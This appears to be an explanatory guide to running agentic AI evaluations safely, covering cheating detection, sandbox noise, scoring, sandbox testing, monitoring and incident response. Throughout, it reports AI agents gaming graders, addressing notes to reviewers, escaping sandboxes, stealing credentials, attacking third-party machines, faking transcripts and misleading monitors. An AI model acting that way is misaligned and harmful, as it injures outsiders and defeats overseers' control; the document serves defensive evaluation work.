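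Models can learn to address their graders without being told to. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit. It reported no cases of the notes fooling a grader.

The audit's checklist recommends marking the agent's text clearly, removing passages that look like instructions, requiring the verdict in a fixed format, and checking it against simple rules where possible. None of these guarantees that the model will ignore hostile text. The grader's sandbox should therefore have a closed network and contain no credentials or answers to other tasks. It should also be separate from the agent's sandbox. In *DAYJOB*, the agent and grader share a container, so a program that the agent had altered could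 give the grader false evidence.

### Looking for cheating afterwards

Separation can't stop every shortcut, so evaluators also need to examine the runs. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, used models to read every run, then checked each suspected case by hand against the commands, the instructions and the grader. It counted a shortcut only if the agent tried it and the commands themselves showed its purpose. Shortcuts that failed or that the agent later reversed also counted.

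Studies that count only successful cheating will report lower rates than studies that also count attempts. *Incident-Arena* (2026) counts attempts, exploits, and exploits that earned the reward separately. In an earlier version of its tasks, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run code on the grader's machine.

Asking the model whether it cheated isn't enough, because in AISI's tests models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Model reviewers also miss cheating, particularly in large projects. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

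Evaluators can also give agents less reason to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### When the sandbox fails correct work

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a mismatch between Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

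The cause was how Anthropic enforced each task's memory and processor recommendations. Container systems have separate settings for the resources they reserve and the limit at which they kill the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, and kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same.

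| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. It hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before, for example by installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

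A resource limit can favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing common data-analysis packages, which uses up a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others use only Python's standard library and stay within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. The score rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory, in a test of 227 problems run ten times each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

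Anthropic recommends setting the reserved amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that the extra room doesn't raise the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. A task with a recommended amount of 2 GB would have 2 GB reserved and a kill limit of 6 GB.

Correct work can also fail because a package is missing. If the grader installs its test tools at the start of each run, a closed network or a brief outage at the package server will make every solution fail, so the tools belong in the grader's image. The image can change, because a name such as `python:3.12-bookworm` may point to a newer version next month. Adding the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, to the name keeps the image fixed.

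When a command in Inspect's built-in sandboxes prints more than 10 MB, Inspect keeps only the end of the output and still reports success. Test results printed at the beginning would be lost, even though a random string printed at the end would survive. UK AISI advises writing long output to a file and reading it with `read_file`, because `read_file` raises an error when a file exceeds its size limit.

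Running the reference solutions first shows how often correct work fails in a sandbox. Tensorlake, a company that sells sandboxes, reports a score of 0.955 for Terminal-Bench 2.0's own solutions. With 89 tasks, that means about four reference solutions failed, though the score alone doesn't show whether the sandbox, the tests or the solutions were at fault. Another check is to run an agent that submits nothing, which should score zero on every task.

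### Telling an overrun from a sandbox failure

If `incr_list` contains an endless loop, the time limit expires and the answer is wrong. The limit can also expire because Docker has stopped responding, in which case the function may still be correct. Inspect lets each type of sandbox report a reason for a timeout, so a grader can treat the two cases differently.

| Reason | Meaning | Suggested treatment |
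|---|---|---|
| `command` | The program ran past its own deadline | Count as a wrong answer |
| `no_response` | The sandbox didn't reply, and the program may still be running | Raise an error and leave the sample unscored |
| `unknown` | The sandbox can't tell which of these happened | Raise an error and leave the sample unscored |
| None given | The sandbox doesn't classify timeouts | Count as wrong, or raise an error to be strict |

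In UK AISI's example, a timeout without a reason counts as wrong, which matches how older graders behave. A stricter grader accepts only `command` as the reason, but it will produce more errors with sandboxes that don't report reasons.

Even `command` identifies only what ended the program, not why it was slow. A correct solution can exceed its time limit because too many samples are sharing the machine or because the isolation slows it down. Evaluators should time the reference solutions with the full number of samples running and set the limit well above the slowest time.

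In Inspect, an agent that tries to read a file that doesn't exist receives the error and can try again. If the connection to a remote container breaks, the sample ends in an error state. Some sandboxes retry a command up to twice after it times out. Evaluators should set `timeout_retry=False` for commands that are unsafe to repeat, such as one that adds a row to a database.

### Counting the runs that went wrong

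Suppose a model would solve 300 of an evaluation's 500 samples in a working sandbox, but faults end 20 of the runs (4%). If the faults occur at random, they should end about 12 runs that would have passed. Counting the 20 interrupted runs as failures gives 288 ÷ 500 = 57.6%. Excluding them gives 288 ÷ 480 = 60%, the true rate, and rerunning them gives the same result.

Excluding runs that hit faults gives an accurate score only if the faults are random. In Anthropic's study they weren't, because most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

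| Runs that the faults hit | Counted as failures | Excluded | Rerun without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 57.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Only runs that would have failed | 60.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Only runs that would have passed | 56.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% |

Rerunning is the safest choice, as long as the evaluator reruns samples because of a fault and never because of their score. If the evaluator reran all 200 unsolved samples and a tenth of them passed the second time, the score would rise to 64% because the model had a second chance. If a run repeatedly exceeds its memory limit and the limit is meant to be part of the task, the run is a failure. If the limit was set too low by mistake, the evaluator should raise it and rerun every sample for every model in the comparison.

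An agent could also cheat by crashing its sandbox to get a rerun. Thaman counts crashes and timeouts as failures for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to allow one rerun when evidence from outside the sandbox suggests a fault, and to count a second crash as a failure until someone has read the transcript.

How evaluators treat cheating can change a result by far more than these few points. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks were left without any data. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

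### What to report with a score

Scores are hard to compare without their execution conditions. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging several runs reduces that variation but wouldn't recover the 2.4 points lost to sandbox faults in the example, because the faults lower the average too.

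Evaluation reports should mention missing samples even when the reason is innocent. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

The table shows what a report on the 500-sample evaluation might include. The entries are illustrative.

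| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Software | Harness version, and the sandbox image with its digest |
| Isolation | Docker container, with the Docker version |
| Resources | 1 processor core, 2 GB of memory reserved, killed at 6 GB |
| Time limits | 30 seconds per test program, 1 hour per sample |
| Network | None for the agent or the grader |
| Samples | 500 planned, 500 scored, 1 run each |
| Sandbox failures | 20, of which 14 were timeouts without a response and 6 were crashed containers |
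| Reruns | 20, one for each sandbox failure, all completed |
| Cheating | 5 attempts, 2 of them successful, both counted as failures |
| Score | 60.0%, or 57.6% if sandbox failures count as wrong |

Publishing the record for each sample lets others apply a different rule. The *OWE-Bench* audit data list every deliberate attempt found in the audited leaderboard runs and the reward each one received. They also include eleven borderline cases that the auditors decided not to count.

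## Testing the sandbox, watching the run and stopping it

A published score marked "no network" is only as reliable as the check that the sandbox had no network access, because the sandbox that starts can differ from the one specified in the configuration file.

### Checking the settings that took effect

With Docker, an evaluator can start one sample and run `docker inspect` on its container to see which networks it joined and what memory limit it has. For Hawk, METR advises rendering the task's sandbox values before a sensitive run, which produces the settings that Kubernetes will receive. The lists of permitted destinations in those settings should contain only what the evaluator intended. An entry of `*` or `world` allows access to the whole internet.

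These settings are easy to misread. When a sandbox uses Hawk's egress proxy, `allowDomains` is empty even though the sandbox can reach some hosts, because Hawk lists those hosts in a separate network policy. A service with no runtime in the rendered settings normally runs in an ordinary container, so METR warns against assuming that it uses gVisor. Hawk doesn't yet validate the configuration or test the sandbox automatically before a cybersecurity evaluation, so a person has to do both.

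The evaluator should then try to connect from inside the sandbox. For a sandbox that should be offline, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
import socket

for host in ["1.1.1.1", "example.com"]:
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, 443), timeout=5).close()
        print(host, "REACHABLE")
    except OSError as error:
        print(host, "blocked:", error)
```

The script tries to connect to an IP address as well as a hostname, because a sandbox that can't look up hostnames may still allow connections to IP addresses. The evaluator should submit the script through the harness in place of a model's output, so that it runs where the model's code would run.

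If the sandbox has an allowlist, the test should also try to reach a permitted host, the package server, the cloud provider's credential addresses and another sample's sandbox. If the permitted host doesn't respond, either the allowlist or the test is wrong.

Some Hawk sandboxes send traffic through a proxy that accepts each connection before it reaches the destination, so every port looks open whether or not the sandbox can reach the destination. A more reliable test is to request a page from a server that the evaluator runs and check whether the request arrived.

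### SandboxEval

Rabin and colleagues built SandboxEval to run a much wider set of checks. They wrote its 51 tests by hand in Python after finding that most of the tests Code Llama, a code-writing model, generated for them couldn't run as written.

| What the tests try to do | Number of tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about the system and its files | 19 | List environment variables, users and running processes |
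| Change files | 17 | Delete a file, overwrite it or change its owner |
| Communicate with the outside | 8 | Fetch a web page, send an email, upload to cloud storage |
| Do serious damage | 7 | Fill the disk, gain root access, shut down the machine |

Rabin and colleagues tried the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff ran the code under gVisor as an ordinary user and blocked almost all network traffic. It stopped every attempt to communicate with the outside or cause serious damage, and the code could write only to the system folders `/proc` and `/tmp`. But the tests found environment variables containing keys and internet addresses, which prompted a review of whether the container needed them. On an unprotected research laptop, every communication test succeeded, and so did the attempts to force a restart or shutdown.

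Many of the tests don't carry out the dangerous action, so a pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. To test file changes safely, the researchers checked whether the code had permission to make them. For some damaging operations, they used substitutes, such as treating a blocked network as evidence that a flood of web requests would fail.

The suite also counts a test as "denied" if it doesn't return the expected result, so a failure caused by a missing Python library could be mistaken for protection. Running the same tests on an unprotected machine shows which ones can succeed.

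An evaluator should run the tests on every machine in an exercise, not just the agent's. Tests on the agent's machine alone would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's incident with Claude Opus 4.7, whose container had direct internet access. They could have missed the one in the incident with the internal research model, which Anthropic explains reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack.

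No fixed list of tests can rule out an undiscovered flaw. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on July 6. About 35 hours later, an agent reached a public website, according to OpenAI's timeline.

### Letting the model look for a way out

Anthropic's August rules for outside evaluators add an adaptive test. The model under evaluation examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

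OpenAI's timeline supports that advice. Agents first wrote a file to the package server on April 20, but 36 days passed before they used the server to reach outside hosts. A model that spends one afternoon on the test could easily miss a flaw that agents will find in later runs. The test result also applies only to that model and configuration, so a stronger model needs a new test.

The evaluator should next do a small trial run with ordinary tasks. To rehearse the response, the evaluator can include one sample with a scripted attempt to contact a forbidden host, then check whether the attempt appears in the log, whether an alert reaches the person on duty, and how long that person takes to stop the run.

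### Making sure that each task can be solved

Across many attempts at OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were only 22% of the tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the package server came from this group, OpenAI reports. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of the 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible. A reference solution that works inside the sandbox shows that a task is possible. When nobody has a solution, as can happen with newly discovered software flaws, the evaluator should at least give the agent a permitted way to stop.

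A task can also become impossible partway through. In the incident with Anthropic's internal research model, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours while the model was still working. In another incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally created an address conflict that made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task with a command, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine. A harness should check throughout the run that the target still responds, and the trial run should test the command for giving up.

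Anthropic tested such a command by replaying parts of the internal model's run with new instructions, which let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and the model gave a valid reason. The model stopped within four turns in every replay that began when it found its target down. In replays that began later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

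### Wording the limits

Anthropic wants prompts to give an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim can lead the model to treat real websites as simulated.

The prompt should also name the permitted targets and actions. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents did. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, UK AISI's agents had internet access but no explicit list of prohibited uses.

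Anthropic replayed recorded runs from shortly before a harmful action, changing the text to measure its effect. Claude Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's site or data in 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a domain record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already recognized that the company was real, so information about permission changed its behaviour more than further evidence of this did.

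The position of the instruction mattered with Mythos 5. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Mythos 5's run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a limit stated only at the start could lose much of its effect. The replays can't confirm this because they began after the model had started on a harmful course of action, and an earlier instruction might have prevented that. Still, a harness can repeat the limits regularly with little overhead.

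These experiments also didn't compare Anthropic's two example sentences directly. The case for using an instruction rather than a claim rests on the July incidents and the general finding that explicit prohibitions work.

Even clear limits don't stop every model. In simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Rates would probably be lower in ordinary evaluations, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that the situation was simulated.

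### Watching the run

Evaluators should keep some records outside the sandbox, where the agent can't easily alter them. Hawk's egress proxy logs the method, host, path and status code of each request it forwards, along with a limited number of refused requests. METR warns that the log can lose records, so an empty log doesn't prove that nothing happened. The usual `hawk logs` command leaves these records out, so an operator has to retrieve them from an archive.

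A network log can miss an attack on the machine underneath the sandbox. Host sensors watch for signs of one, such as a process gaining administrator rights. Tripwires are decoys, such as a password that opens nothing, that raise an alert when someone uses them. An agent doing ordinary work has little reason to use one. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the decoy has to be outside the permitted targets, because trying every password may be part of the task. OpenAI is adding host sensors, tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

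A monitor can also read the agent's commands and reasoning, usually with the help of another model. Anthropic ran two of its existing monitors on transcripts from its July incidents: an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, and Claude Code's auto mode.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor with access to the reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Caught the incident because the model described the harm |
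| Offline monitor without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | No figure published | Would probably have missed the incident |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |

The reasoning misled the monitor in the Mythos 5 case, but with the internal research model it was the only part that revealed the harm. An evaluator should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if the monitor flags anything either time.

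Anthropic suspects that auto mode blocked so little in the last case because the attack resembled an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. A monitor needs a list of permitted targets to distinguish attacks that are part of the exercise from attacks on outsiders. Anthropic's August rules require evaluators to supply that list.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a blocking classifier that responds to escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents but gives no detection rate. It is less certain how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape, because Anthropic built them in response to these incidents.

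### Stopping the run

OpenAI had warnings about its agents well before they reached Hugging Face. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. When on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the June 27 alert, they already knew its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network.

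OpenAI has since set rules for alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On June 27, the staff had an explanation for the alert, but it was not a false alarm. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require escalation and who has the authority to stop a run.

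Even 30-minute limits on notification and investigation can be too long. On July 11, an agent uploaded its malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35. The first confidential data came back three minutes later, and by 05:04 the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board. If notification and investigation had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at about 05:35. For a clear violation, such as contact with a forbidden host, the harness should end the sample automatically, before anyone investigates.

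OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, early enough for the rule to work. It made this estimate in hindsight, after studying the incident. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and on tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type, or every run of a given agent or task.

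Such tools are useful because stopping one run may leave other parts of the problem active. On July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version. An evaluator should keep a list of every sandbox, credential and model version in use so staff know what to turn off.

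### After the run

When the samples finish, the evaluator should save the logs and transcripts, then destroy the sandboxes. After an incident, investigators may also need a copy of the disks. OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on July 5 and preserved the server's storage before bringing a rebuilt one online.

Anything an agent leaves in a shared service can help the next one. On July 19, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache. They used it to create a new administrator token. When a signing key is exposed, staff must replace it as well as revoke stolen tokens, because anyone with the key can make more. They should also look for accounts, files and programs that agents created on outside services.

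Searching transcripts can find incidents that live monitoring missed, but only if the search includes the transcripts in which they occurred. Anthropic's July review covered runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to find those runs, and the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. That set contained the January incident. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR.

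In a wider search, Anthropic first filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which left 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Smaller organizations can use the same two steps, since the first needs only a simple text search.

Greenblatt and the other investigators found that agents can fake parts of transcripts, so evaluators should compare them with network and host logs.

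The evaluator should notify anyone whose systems or data the agent touched, along with the model's developer and any supplier whose software had a flaw. Out-Law reports that UK AISI quarantined its test environments, disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it detected the activity. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely involvement on the day it made the connection. Anthropic contacted the affected organizations three days after identifying its July cases, according to its first report.

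### How long detection took

Noticing the incidents took much longer than reporting them. The table shows the delay from the first known activity to the day the evaluator identified the incident. The start date for UK AISI comes from its technical paper, which Willison quotes.

| Incident | Activity began | Evaluator identified it | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's network exercises | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days | Unusual data transfers |
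| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | An alert on OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | July 24 | About 3 months, for the earliest | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |

Both of the shorter delays involved live security monitoring. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing a random 5% of transcripts would miss a single bad run 95% of the time. Four cases are too few to measure how much live monitoring helps, and the incidents differed in how much suspicious traffic they produced. OpenAI's nine-day delay looks worse because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI made the connection.

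Reporting laws don't shorten these delays. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The Next Web points out that such duties begin only when a company knows what happened, which in the January case would have been August.
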